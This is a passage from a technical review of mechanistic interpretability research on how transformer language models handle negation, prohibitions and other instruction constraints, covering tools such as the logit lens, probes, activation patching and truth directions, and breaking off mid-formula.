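# How language models represent negation and instruction constraints: what mechanistic studies have found

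## Negation, prohibition and other constraints, and the tools used to study them

Large language models produce text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how they do it from the numbers that the network computes along the way, instead of judging only the text that comes out. One of the field's best-developed subjects is plain factual completion, as in "The Colosseum is in the country of". Less is settled about prompts that contain a "not", forbid a word, or lay down what shape the answer should take. Three such prompts look much alike:

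- "An animal that is not an amphibian is a"
- "Name the capital of France; do not say Paris"
- "Answer in under 20 words"

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the first of these, which contains a negation, an operation that reverses a statement's truth conditions. Adding "not" changes "frog" from a correct continuation to a wrong one, and "mammal" from wrong to correct. "Frog" is wrong because it would make the sentence false, not because the model has been forbidden to print it.

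The second prompt contains a prohibition, or negated instruction, which is an instruction to keep something out of the output. The "not" restricts only what the model may print and doesn't change the fact that the capital of France is Paris. A good answer therefore has to avoid the word "Paris", perhaps by saying "the City of Light" or by explaining that the instruction excludes the only correct name. The third prompt has no "not", but it states a constraint, which is a requirement on the form or content of the answer that is separate from the question asked. Prohibitions are one kind of constraint, but negations aren't constraints because they are part of the question.

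A model could handle one of these and fail another. It might complete the first prompt with "mammal" but still print "Paris" in response to the second, because working out what lies outside a category is different from holding back a word that the rest of the prompt strongly favours. Conversely, a simple software filter can keep "Paris" from ever appearing by setting its score to minus infinity before the model picks each token, but that filter doesn't help with the amphibian sentence. A model that passes both tests may still write 35 words when the limit is 20, because keeping to the limit requires some running estimate of length.

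Representing a constraint also differs from complying with it. A model represents a constraint if its internal activations carry information about it, and complies if its finished answer satisfies it. A model asked for the capital of France "in under 20 words" will probably comply, but the answer is one word long even without the instruction, so compliance here is no evidence that the instruction had any effect. A model can also represent a constraint and still give an answer that violates it.

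### Kinds of constraint

Classifying constraints roughly by what the user asks for is enough for most purposes. The kinds of constraint differ in how early an observer can tell whether the model has broken or kept them.

| Kind | Example | When a breach shows | When compliance is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words to avoid | "do not use the word Paris" | at the token that completes the word | at the end of the answer |
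| Words to include | "mention the Seine" | at the end of the answer | at the token that completes the word |
| Length | "under 20 words" | at the twentieth word | at the end of the answer |
| Format | "reply in valid JSON" | often at the first token, if the reply opens with "Sure" | at the end of the answer |
| Language | "answer in French" | usually within a few words | at the end of the answer |

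A single token can break an instruction to avoid a word, while one or a few tokens can satisfy an instruction to include one. Length is harder to classify because an upper limit doesn't rule out any particular word and restricts the model only once it reaches the last permitted word. A lower limit, such as "at least 200 words", is more like an instruction to include a word, since the model satisfies it permanently on reaching the 200th word and breaks it only by stopping sooner.

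Most interpretability methods measure the scores for one next token. Researchers can study a prohibition this way by writing a prompt whose natural next token is the forbidden word and checking how far its score drops. But the measurement covers only one position, and a model that avoids "Paris" as its first word may print it six words later. A word can also span several tokens. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". A model forbidden to use that word would not have broken the ban after producing only "un". For length or format, researchers usually have to look for a trace of the requirement inside the model and then check separately whether the whole answer meets it.

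### What happens inside a transformer

Nearly all the models in this literature are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers, and then revises those vectors through a stack of layers. In an example from Keller and Eisenmann, the vector for "bat" may start with features of both sport and animals, then lose the animal features once the layers have brought in the word "baseball" from earlier in the text.

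The revision takes the form of addition. Write $h_i^{l}$ for the vector at token position $i$ after layer $l$. Then

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + m_i^{l}$$

where $a_i^{l}$ is the output of the layer's attention heads and $m_i^{l}$ the output of its MLP. This running vector is the residual stream. Unrolled over all the layers, the final vector is the original embedding plus the sum of every attention and MLP output on the way. Because each component contributes one term to a sum, researchers can ask what any single term did.

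Attention heads are the components that move information between positions. For each position, a head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, takes a weighted average of their (transformed) vectors, and adds the result to the stream. Because a mask blocks all later positions, the vector at "France" in "Name the capital of France; do not say Paris" can't contain any information about the prohibition. In "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", "not" comes before "amphibian", so the vector at "amphibian" can contain information about it.

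An MLP, or feed-forward network, works on one position at a time. It expands that position's vector, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back to the original size. Researchers often interpret it as a key-value memory, in which particular patterns in the input trigger particular additions to the residual stream.

At the last position of the prompt, the model multiplies the final vector by the unembedding matrix to get one raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. To compare two candidate answers $a$ and $b$, researchers often use the logit difference, which is the logit of $a$ minus the logit of $b$. A difference of 2 means $a$ is about 7.4 times as probable as $b$, since the ratio of their probabilities is $e^2$.

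### The tools

*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) explains several standard methods with the prompt "The capital city of France is", which a model should continue with "Paris". The explanations of all six tools below use the same prompt.

The logit lens multiplies an intermediate vector by the unembedding matrix, as if it were the final one. Applying it at the word "is" after each layer shows the depth at which "Paris" becomes the top token. The readings are correlational, and they can be poor in early layers. In more than half of BLOOM's earlier layers, the top token is often just the input token. The lens also misses information that doesn't bear directly on the next token. For example, a model that completes "English translation for nourriture is" with "food" may well have detected that "nourriture"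 is French, but Rai and colleagues point out that the lens is unlikely to show this.

A probe is a simple classifier. To train one, a researcher collects the vectors at "is" from several hundred prompts of this kind, labels each prompt by whether its country is in Europe, and trains the probe to predict the label from the vector. High accuracy on new prompts shows that the vectors contain the information in an accessible form, but not that any later component uses it. The continent might be recoverable only because "France" is, and the model might arrive at "Paris" without using the continent. Likewise, a probe can detect that a prompt forbids a word even if the model doesn't use that information. This is the most important limit of probes for studying constraints, because a successful probe is easily mistaken for evidence that the model acts on the rule.

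Settling that requires an intervention such as activation patching, in which the experimenter runs the model on the France prompt and on "The capital city of Italy is", then repeats one run with a single activation copied from the other. If moving one head's output from the Italy run into the France run shifts the answer towards "Rome", that output affects the answer. Patching from the altered prompt into the intact one tests whether a component is necessary, while patching the other way tests whether it is enough to restore the answer, at least in part. Rai and colleagues recommend logit difference as the metric, partly because probability alone can miss components that push the correct answer down. That is a serious gap when studying prohibitions, because a model has to push down an otherwise correct word to comply.

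Ablation is a blunter method. It disables a component by replacing its output with zeros, or with its average over many prompts, and checks whether the model still predicts "Paris". A large drop suggests that the component mattered, but it can also mean that the replacement put the model in a state that never occurred in training. Even an average can do this. If a component's outputs lie on a circle, for example, their mean is at the centre, where no real output falls. The absence of a drop is also ambiguous, since other components may compensate. Zhou and colleagues use a gentler variant called Attention Sink, in which a head can attend only to the current token and the first token of the sequence. Heads tend to attend to the first token by default, and across six models these two positions already received 64% to 80% of the final token's attention, so the restriction should disturb the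 model less than deleting the head entirely.

Single units in a network often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) addresses this problem. It is a second network trained to rewrite an activation $x$ as a sum $\sum_i \alpha_i f_i$ over a large dictionary of features $f_i$, with most of the coefficients $\alpha_i$ at zero. For the France prompt, one would hope to find a feature for France and another for capital cities. Having few active features makes the activation much easier to interpret. According to Zhou and colleagues, the MLPs of modern models have more than 10,000 intermediate units, and an SAE can cut the active features to fewer than 100. However, a human or another language model has to label the features, and a feature can help reconstruct the activation while having little effect on the model's output.

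Steering adds a chosen direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. For example, researchers can subtract the average activation for prompts about France from the average for prompts about Italy, add the difference while the model processes the France prompt, and check whether it outputs "Rome". Success shows that the direction can produce the behaviour, but not that the model normally relies on it. Strong steering, like ablation, may also put the model in an unnatural state.

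### How models recall facts

Researchers have used most of these tools to study factual recall, and their account of it is the natural comparison for negation and constraints. They divide a fact into a subject (the Space Needle), a relation ("is located in the city of") and an answer (Seattle).

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a form of patching called causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on a factual prompt, then ran it again with random noise added to the embeddings of the prompt's subject, which usually made the answer wrong. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored a single internal state to its value from the first run. The indirect effect of that state is the increase in the probability of the correct answer from the second run to the third.

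Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. The researchers had expected strong effects just before the output, but not this early in the sentence. When they restored MLP and attention outputs separately at that position, the MLPs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers look up stored properties of the subject, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

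In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) turned this into a three-step account. They based it on GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, using about 1,200 queries for each model that it answered correctly.

1. In the early and middle layers, the MLPs enrich the vector at the last subject token with many facts about the subject. When Geva and colleagues read these vectors with the logit lens, close to half of the top 50 tokens were words related to the subject. For "Iron Man" they included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". Cancelling the early MLP outputs in GPT-2 cut that share by about 88%, whereas cancelling attention cut it by less than 30%.
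2. Information about the relation travels to the last position of the prompt.
3. Attention heads in the upper layers extract the one attribute that fits the relation from the enriched subject vector.

The evidence for the order of the second and third steps comes from attention knockout, a kind of ablation that prevents one position from attending to another over a band of layers. Blocking the last position from attending to the subject lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%, mostly when the block was in the middle-to-upper layers. Blocking it from attending to the other words lowered the probability by 35% to 45% when the block was in earlier layers.

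To test extraction, the researchers checked whether the token that an attention update promoted most was also the model's final answer. In GPT-2, this happened in at least one layer for 68% of queries, compared with 31% for MLP updates. The heads did more than copy, because the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average when read directly from the subject vector. The third step therefore describes most queries, but not a sizeable minority. The researchers also warn that the logit lens is only approximate, and that a knockout may fail to block information that moves between positions in earlier layers.

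Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, then looked at how the pieces combine, mainly in Pythia-2.8b and with a small hand-written set of facts. Because the residual stream is a sum, they could calculate how much each head adds to the logit of each candidate answer, and split that amount by the words the head was attending to. Given "The Colosseum is in the country of", some heads attend to the subject and promote things associated with the Colosseum, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Other heads attend to the relation and promote countries in general, without favoring Italy. A third group does both, and the MLPs at the final position also promote countries in general. "Italy" gets the highest logit because it is promoted both as a country and as something associated with the Colosseum.

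In their definition, a model computes an answer additively when several components each contribute directly to the correct logit, differ in what else they promote, and reinforce one another on the correct answer, even if no single component ranks it first. Their toy example tests whether a number is divisible by 6. The number gets one point towards "yes" if it is even and another if it is a multiple of 3, while "no" always gets 1.5 points. Only multiples of 6 score higher for "yes" than for "no", although no step checks for divisibility by 6 directly.

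The strongest sign that the contributions are independent is that a head can promote an attribute that is irrelevant to the question. A head that extracts sports still promotes "basketball" when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of", because it responds to the subject whatever the question is. The other contributions have to outweigh it for the model to answer correctly.

Later work has kept the general account but qualified most of its details, including the location. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduces the causal-tracing pattern in Gemma-2-2B, with the MLPs mattering most relative to attention in layers 3 to 10. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated the tracing on other model families. GPT and LLaMA models matched the earlier result, but in Qwen-based models the early attention layers mattered more than the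 MLPs. A second test, which held those attention layers at their corrupted values, barely changed the effect and so seemed to contradict the first. Choe and colleagues judged that test too weak to suppress attention, and a third method, zeroing the outputs of five layers at a time, supported the first. Because the study used a sample of 100 facts and its methods disagreed, it is better evidence that the MLP result isn't universal than of what happens in Qwen instead.

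Two studies have also weakened the idea that the model looks up a fact in a single place. In 2024 Yao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, searched GPT-2 for the smallest set of connections that could still produce a given kind of fact. Under 10% of the connections preserved over 70% of performance, but these ran through heads and MLPs in many layers. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) reports that there is redundancy within the enrichment step, and that enrichment and extraction can also take place at the relation and at the final position. Ablation results therefore need to be read with caution, since removing one route may do little if another carries the same fact.

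The second step has held up well. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which researchers isolated the relation from the subject at the final token and transplanted it into other prompts. The order of events may come partly from the mask on later positions, which makes a left-to-right model process "Colosseum" before "country". Diffusion language models have no such mask, and in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) the subject's vector incorporates the wording of the relation in the first layer. Letting the subject tokens attend only to the relation recovered 84% of that layer's effect.

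The extension closest to a constraint concerns dates. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) covers prompts in which a stated year determines the correct answer. In four open-weight models, the year changes the subject's vector and also reaches the final position directly, where MLPs convert it into a preference for the right answer. These two contributions are additive, so a condition on a fact can fit the additive pattern, though a year differs from a prohibition in that it changes which answer is true.

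Adding up the separate effects of each word explains negation much less well. Zhou and colleagues point out that "Colosseum" and "country" each favour "Italy" independently, whereas "not" can attach to any concept and so favours no particular answer. Adding the effects of "not" and "amphibian" therefore still favours "frog". To answer "mammal", the model has to use "not" to change the effect of "amphibian", either by building a representation of "not an amphibian" or by suppressing amphibian answers.

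## Registering a negation without answering correctly

Researchers have disagreed since at least 2020 about whether language models respond to "not". The dispute began with BERT, an early transformer that fills in blanked-out words. Kassner and Schütze argued that pre-training doesn't teach such models enough about negation, but later studies found that some of them do respond to it if the prompt supplies enough context. Zhou and colleagues took the disagreement as a hint that a model can contain two competing mechanisms, one that processes the negation and one that bypasses it. If so, a test that scores only the final answer will miss the first mechanism whenever the second determines that answer.

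### Accuracy and sensitivity

To measure the two separately, Zhou and colleagues built pairs of prompts that differ by one word. The positive prompt $P_+$ might be "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a", and the negated prompt $P_-$ has "not" in place of "indeed". Each pair has an answer $y_+$ that is correct for the positive prompt ("frog") and an answer $y_-$ that is correct for the negated one ("dog"). They wrote 81 questions by hand, used GPT-4 to bring the total to 162, and made 648 pairs by putting each question into four templates, such as "Here is a list of animals that are not amphibians:".

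Write $\Delta(P; a, b)$ for the logit difference between $a$ and $b$ at the end of prompt $P$. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher logit:

$$\mathrm{Acc}_+ = \Pr\left[\Delta(P_+; y_+, y_-) > 0\right], \qquad \mathrm{Acc}_- = \Pr\left[\Delta(P_-; y_-, y_+) > 0\right]$$

Sensitivity is the share of pairs in which the negation moves the scores in the right direction:

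$$\mathrm{Sensitivity} = \Pr\left[\Delta(P_-; y_-, y_+) > \Delta(P_+; y_-, y_+)\right]$$

The two measures can disagree, as these invented logits show:

| Prompt | "frog" | "dog" | "dog" minus "frog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "...that is indeed an amphibian is a" | 15 | 10 | −5 |
| "...that is not an amphibian is a" | 13 | 12 | −1 |

"Frog" is about 148 times as probable as "dog" when the prompt contains "indeed", but only 2.7 times as probable when it contains "not". The pair counts towards sensitivity because the log-probability of "dog" minus that of "frog" rises from −5 to −1. It counts against negative accuracy because the answer to the negated prompt is still "frog".

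Six open base models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters, none of them trained to follow instructions, gave the following results.

| Model | Positive accuracy | Negative accuracy | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% |
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% |

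On negated prompts, the correct answer gets the higher score only about half the time, and the failures include completions such as "An animal that cannot fly is a bird". Yet "not" moves the scores in the right direction in at least 95% of pairs. For Llama-3.1, these two rates together imply that in at least 47% of all pairs, the scores move in the right direction but the wrong answer still ranks higher.

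Sensitivity is a weak requirement, though, because it counts a shift of any size. If the logit of "dog" rose from 10 to 10.01 and nothing else changed, the pair would count just as much as one in which "dog" overtook "frog". To check that the shifts aren't random, Zhou and colleagues replaced the real answers with arbitrary words 500 times for each model. The average shift was larger for the real answers (p < 0.002). So the models do respond to "not", but a sensitivity of 97% doesn't mean that they handle 97% of negations well.

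Accuracy also has a weakness, because it compares only two words and the researchers might have picked an unusual pair. They therefore repeated the test with several correct and several incorrect answers per prompt, averaging the logits in each group. Negative accuracy was somewhat higher, at 53% to 64%, but still far below positive accuracy.

### Shortcut attention heads

Zhou and colleagues attribute the wrong answers to what they call shortcut attention heads. These are heads in the middle-to-late layers that promote "frog" because it goes with "amphibian", whether or not there is a "not" in between. To test this, they used a cumulative version of their Attention Sink ablation:

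1. Choose a layer $i$.
2. From layer $i$ to the last layer, restrict every head to the current token and the first one, a start-of-text marker with no content.
3. Leave the earlier layers and all the MLPs running as usual.
4. Measure negative accuracy, then repeat with a different $i$.

After layer $i$, the final position can still process information it already has, but it can't receive any more from "not" or "amphibian". If late attention were helping with the negation, blocking it should lower accuracy.

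Disabling late attention raised accuracy on negated prompts in all six models. Accuracy rose from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama-3.1 when attention was disabled from layer 17 of 32 onward, and from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral when it was disabled from layer 18 of 32. Accuracy on positive prompts fell only slightly, since it had almost reached its normal level by that depth. Reading the answer from an intermediate layer with the logit lens, which skips the later MLPs as well as the later attention, also improved accuracy in every model, but by less. Overall, late attention therefore makes the wrong answer more likely on negated prompts. Disabling attention in only a few layers around layer 14 of Llama-3.1, however, sharply reduced accuracy, because attention at that depth carries the negation itself.

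These gains come from trying the possible layers in each model and reporting the highest accuracy. Zhou and colleagues don't describe a separate set of questions for choosing the layer, and picking the best of 28 to 42 layers on the same data used for scoring will overstate the benefit. That probably doesn't account for all of the 17-point gain in Llama-3.1, but it matters more for the two Qwen models, which gained about 8 points each, especially as the 648 pairs come from only 162 questions. The researchers also present the ablation as a ready-made remedy, so it would be useful to know whether a layer chosen on some questions works on others.

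Even at the best layer, negative accuracy reaches only 64% to 69%, compared with 92% to 97% for positive accuracy. The ablation closes about 40% of the gap in Llama-3.1 and Mistral and less than a quarter of it in the Qwen models. The researchers note that a more selective ablation might do better, but on present evidence late shortcuts account for only part of the problem. Because the experiment disables every head in a layer at once, it locates the shortcut within a range of layers but doesn't show which heads are responsible.

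A simpler explanation for a negative accuracy near 50% could be that the models are guessing. To examine this, Zhou and colleagues used checkpoints saved during the pre-training of OLMo-2. Negative accuracy fell steeply early in training, then rose again and levelled off. Guessing would have kept it near 50% throughout. A fall well below that level means that the model was systematically choosing the answer that would be correct without the "not". OLMo-2 was also sensitive to negation from an early stage, so it plausibly learned the association between "amphibian" and "frog" quickly and only later became able to overcome it in about half of cases. The evidence connecting this pattern to shortcut heads is weaker, since it rests on the timing alone.

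### The search for negation heads in GPT-2 Small

Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, did try to identify individual heads. They worked with GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model from 2019, and built 12,000 pairs of affirmative and negated sentences. The pairs cover eight sentence patterns, including capitals, abilities and likes, and seven forms of negation, such as "never", "does not" and "can't". Their measure is the Negation Effect Score (NES):

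$$\mathrm{NES} = \log P(t \mid a) - \log P(t \mid n)$$

Here $t$ is a target word, $a$ is the affirmative beginning of the sentence and $n$ is the negated beginning. Unlike sensitivity, this score measures the size of the change. For sentences about capitals, the mean was 2.04, so the target was typically about 7.7 times as probable after the affirmative beginning as after the negated one.

A positive NES, which means that "not" made the target word less probable, can be good or bad depending on the target. If a model handles "not" correctly, changing "Paris is the capital of" to "Paris is not the capital of" should make "France" less probable, giving a positive NES, and "Spain" more probable, giving a negative one. Al Mofael and colleagues count every positive score as a failure. This is right only if the target fits the negated sentence, and they don't state which sentence it fits. Their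 failure rates range from 25% for sentences about vehicles to 100% for capitals and likes, but if the targets for capitals were the true countries, the 100% would be a perfect result. Scoring a single target word is also a problem because "not" may lower its probability just by making many other continuations plausible. Comparing two candidate answers, as the accuracy and sensitivity measures do, cancels much of that effect.

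To find the heads that most affect the NES, the researchers took the sentences about abilities ("can jump", "cannot jump") and copied activations from the affirmative run into the negated run. The NES changed most when they patched layers 4 and 5, and head 11 in layer 5 (L5H11) was one of the strongest. They then set the outputs of the top-ranked heads to zero during the negated run, using 402 ability pairs not used in the ranking. The NES rose for all five forms of negation in that set, while disabling random heads had almost no effect. But on xNot360, an external benchmark of 360 more varied pairs, disabling the selected heads lowered the mean NES from 0.762 to 0.755.

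The ablation applies only to the negated run, so $\log P(t \mid a)$ stays fixed and the NES can rise only if the target becomes less probable after the negated beginning. The selected heads therefore normally raise the target's probability in negated sentences about abilities and, if the second result is real, lower it slightly on xNot360.

The reversal may occur because the targets differ. A head that carried the meaning of "not" would make "France" less likely and "Spain" more likely, so its effect on the NES would change direction if the targets mostly fitted the negated sentence in one dataset and the affirmative sentence in the other. Alternatively, the heads may have no fixed role in negation. The researchers selected them for their effect in a single sentence pattern, and what they contribute to other sentences depends on the words they attend to. The reversal may also be negligible,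 because a change of 0.007 corresponds to less than 1% of the target's probability.

Al Mofael and colleagues offer a different explanation. They suggest that the heads favour affirmative statements in the paper's own templates, so removing them helps the model respect the negation, but that the heads respond to negation words on xNot360, so removing them does harm. This contradicts their scoring rule, by which the model got worse on their own data, where the score rose, and better on xNot360, where it fell. In a follow-up "rescue" test, they replaced the zeroed outputs with activations from the affirmative run, and the NES rose above its ablated level in both datasets. This doesn't settle the matter, because activations from a sentence with no negation can't show that the model can process negation again.

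The held-out test supports the claim that a few heads in the middle layers of GPT-2 Small affect the next word in negated sentences about abilities, across several wordings of the negation. The results do not establish that the model has a small set of dedicated negation heads. Such heads should push answers towards what the negated sentence requires wherever a negation occurs, but the targets are unclear and the result on xNot360 is near zero.

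### Truth probes and polarity

Other researchers have studied complete statements instead of sentences for the model to finish. They give a model a statement such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia." and use a probe at the final token to test whether the activations distinguish true statements from false ones. Early probes generalised poorly across polarity, which is whether a statement is affirmative or negated. Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on affirmative statements, and it was highly accurate on other affirmative statements. Levinstein and Herrmann found that it failed on negated ones, and concluded that it had learned something that merely correlates with truth in the training data. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, found evidence that sufficiently large models represent truth along a linear direction. A probe could generalise to negated statements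 on new topics only if its training data included negated statements.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed an explanation for the failure. In their approximation, a statement produces the activation

$$\mathbf{a} \approx \boldsymbol{\mu} + \tau\,(\mathbf{t}_G + p\,\mathbf{t}_P)$$

where $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the average activation for the statement's topic, $\tau$ is $+1$ if the statement is true and $-1$ if it is false, and $p$ is $+1$ if it is affirmative and $-1$ if it is negated. The general direction $\mathbf{t}_G$ follows the truth of the whole sentence. The second direction, $\mathbf{t}_P$, follows the product of truth and polarity, which is $+1$ exactly when the sentence would be true with its "not" removed. "The city of Paris is not in Australia" is true, but "The city of Paris is in Australia" is false, so the two directions point opposite ways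 for this statement. For affirmative statements they always agree.

It follows that a probe trained only on affirmative statements can't tell the two apart. True and false affirmative statements differ along $\mathbf{t}_G + \mathbf{t}_P$, and a simple probe will learn roughly that direction. True and false negated statements differ along $\mathbf{t}_G - \mathbf{t}_P$. Applied to a true negated statement, the probe gives a score, relative to the topic average, of

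$$(\mathbf{t}_G + \mathbf{t}_P)\cdot(\mathbf{t}_G - \mathbf{t}_P) = \lVert\mathbf{t}_G\rVert^2 - \lVert\mathbf{t}_P\rVert^2$$

If $\mathbf{t}_G$ is longer than $\mathbf{t}_P$, the probe still works on negated statements. If the two are equally long, it can't separate true negated statements from false ones. If $\mathbf{t}_P$ is longer, it systematically ranks false negated statements above true ones.

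The usual measure for this is AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one. At layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, Bürger and colleagues found that $\mathbf{t}_G$ separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98, whether the statements were affirmative or negated. The second direction scored close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones. They found similar pairs of directions in several other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

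More recent work shows that the balance between the two directions changes with depth. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on affirmative statements about city locations, then tested them on the negated versions. The probes were almost perfect on affirmative statements from layer 4 onwards, but their AUROC on negated statements was about 0 in layers 4 to 10. They worked on both only in the middle layers.

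This is the pattern the dot product predicts. At layer 7, $\mathbf{t}_P$ accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation in the activations and $\mathbf{t}_G$ for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%, and by layer 16 $\mathbf{t}_G$ accounted for more than $\mathbf{t}_P$. The activations in the early layers therefore mostly reflect whether the city and the country belong together, and "not" reverses the result several layers later. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two directions' equal shares at layer 12 are a stage in a transition rather than a lasting feature of how the model represents truth.

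Their result complicates an earlier comparison between models. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, also trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones, across six topics. The probes failed on all six topics for Llama-2-7B, succeeded on four for Llama-3.1-8B and five for Llama-3.1-70B, and succeeded on all six for the instruction-trained version of the 70-billion-parameter model. The researchers inferred that more capable models represent truth more consistently. They may well be right, and their study is one of the few here to include a model much larger than 9 billion parameters. But they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a low bar, and they probed each model at only one layer. For Llama-3.1-8B that was layer 12, in the middle of the transition, so probes a few layers later might have succeeded on some of the topics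 where these failed.

Even a probe that handles negation may work only in some settings. Poulis and colleagues found that putting the question "Is the following correct?" before a statement and the cue "Answer:" after it made the truth directions for simple facts almost perpendicular to the originals. Adding the question without the cue changed the directions only slightly. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight existing probes on 8,916 responses from three models role-playing personas with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the probes failed to flag the falsehoods reliably.

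The probe results are still consistent with models registering a negation without answering correctly. In the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a linear probe can recover the truth of a simple negated statement very well, but the base version of the model gives the higher score to the right completion of a negated prompt only about half the time. The comparison is indirect because judging a finished statement about a city differs from choosing a word to complete a description, and Poulis and colleagues didn't examine what their models would have answered.

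## How "not Y" is computed inside the model

If "not" reliably shifts a model's scores in the right direction, some part of the network must combine "not" with the words it applies to. Zhou and colleagues consider two hypotheses about how this happens in prompts of the form "X that is not Y is". In the amphibian example, X is "an animal" and Y is "an amphibian".

Under the suppression hypothesis, the model promotes tokens related to X, then lowers the scores of those that have property Y. It would raise the scores of "frog", "dog" and every other animal, then lower the score of "frog". Under the construction hypothesis, the model first builds a vector for "not Y", written $\bar{Y}$, which together with X triggers components that promote correct answers. It would raise the scores of "dog" and "mammal" because they fit "not an amphibian". The model contains a vector for "not Y" only under the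 construction hypothesis.

Earlier research gave some support both to the idea that models suppress Y and to the idea that they build a representation of "not Y". Several groups had found attention heads that lower the scores of the tokens they attend to, as suppression requires. In favor of the second idea, some neuroscientists argue that people build an explicit representation of a negated meaning, and a 2021 study of MLPs suggested that language models promote tokens more readily than they suppress them.

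### Why adding the two effects fails

The additive pattern of factual recall can't account for negation, and a little algebra shows exactly where it breaks down. Suppose the logit of each candidate answer $z$ were a sum of independent contributions:

$$\ell(z) = x(z) + v_Y(z) + u_s(z)$$

Here $x$ comes from X, $v_Y$ from the property Y, and $u_s$ from the word $s$, which is either "indeed" or "not". Replacing "indeed" with "not" then changes the gap between "frog" and "dog" by

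$$\left[u_{\text{not}}(\text{frog}) - u_{\text{indeed}}(\text{frog})\right] - \left[u_{\text{not}}(\text{dog}) - u_{\text{indeed}}(\text{dog})\right]$$

Y doesn't appear in this expression, so the replacement would have the same effect on the gap whatever Y was. But "frog" must fall relative to "dog" for "an animal that is not an amphibian" and rise for "an animal that is not a mammal", and no choice of $u$ can do both.

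In both hypotheses, "not" changes what the model does with Y, which avoids the problem. They differ on what information reaches the last position of the prompt. If the model only suppresses, that information should make "frog" and "toad" less likely, and "dog" should be likely only because the word "animal" already makes it so. If the model constructs, the information should itself make alternatives more likely, and which alternatives should depend on Y. A model could also do both.

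### The route through Llama-3.1-8B

Zhou and colleagues traced how "not Y" is computed, mainly in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. In one of their examples, the model has to name things that are not gases at room temperature.

The first stage moves information about "not" to the position of "gas". To detect this, the researchers collected the vectors at the last token of Y from affirmative and negated prompts, reduced them to two dimensions, and trained a linear classifier to distinguish the two kinds of prompt. By layer 4 the classifier was almost perfect on held-out prompts. However, the affirmative prompts have "indeed" where the negated ones have "not", so the classifier could succeed by detecting either word. The result shows that information about the earlier word has reached "gas", but not that the model has combined the two.

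In the two-dimensional plots, negated vectors are shifted from affirmative ones in a roughly constant direction, so at this depth "not gas" looks much like "gas" plus a marker for "not". This is consistent with the algebra above, which rules out separate contributions from "gas" and "not" to the final scores. Later layers can respond to the combination of "gas" and the marker in ways they wouldn't respond to either alone.

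Attention then carries the result to the last position. The researchers tested this with path patching, a form of activation patching that traces how one component affects the output. On a negated prompt that the model answered correctly, they replaced the attention outputs of a few neighbouring layers with those from the affirmative prompt. They kept the attention weights in other layers fixed, let the MLPs recompute, and recorded whether the model switched to the wrong answer. It switched most often when they patched layers near layer 14.

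A switch could mean that the model lost the negation or that the transplanted output added support for the wrong answer. Disabling attention around layer 14 also lowers accuracy, and it avoids this ambiguity because it adds nothing from another prompt. Both methods also pointed to the middle layers in Mistral-7B. This is the best-supported part of the account because two interventions with different weaknesses agree in two models.

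Zhou and colleagues used the logit lens to read what the attention outputs contain. The outputs promoted "solid" for "not gas", "America" for "not in Asia", and "inland" for "not located near the ocean". Words like "solid" and "inland" describe the kind of answer that would be correct, and may not be answers themselves.

Later MLPs turn the description into an answer. To find them, the researchers measured how much each MLP's output raised the correct answer relative to the wrong one. Writing this amount as $C(m, P)$ for MLP $m$ and prompt $P$, they calculated

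$$C(m, P_-) - C(m, P_+)$$

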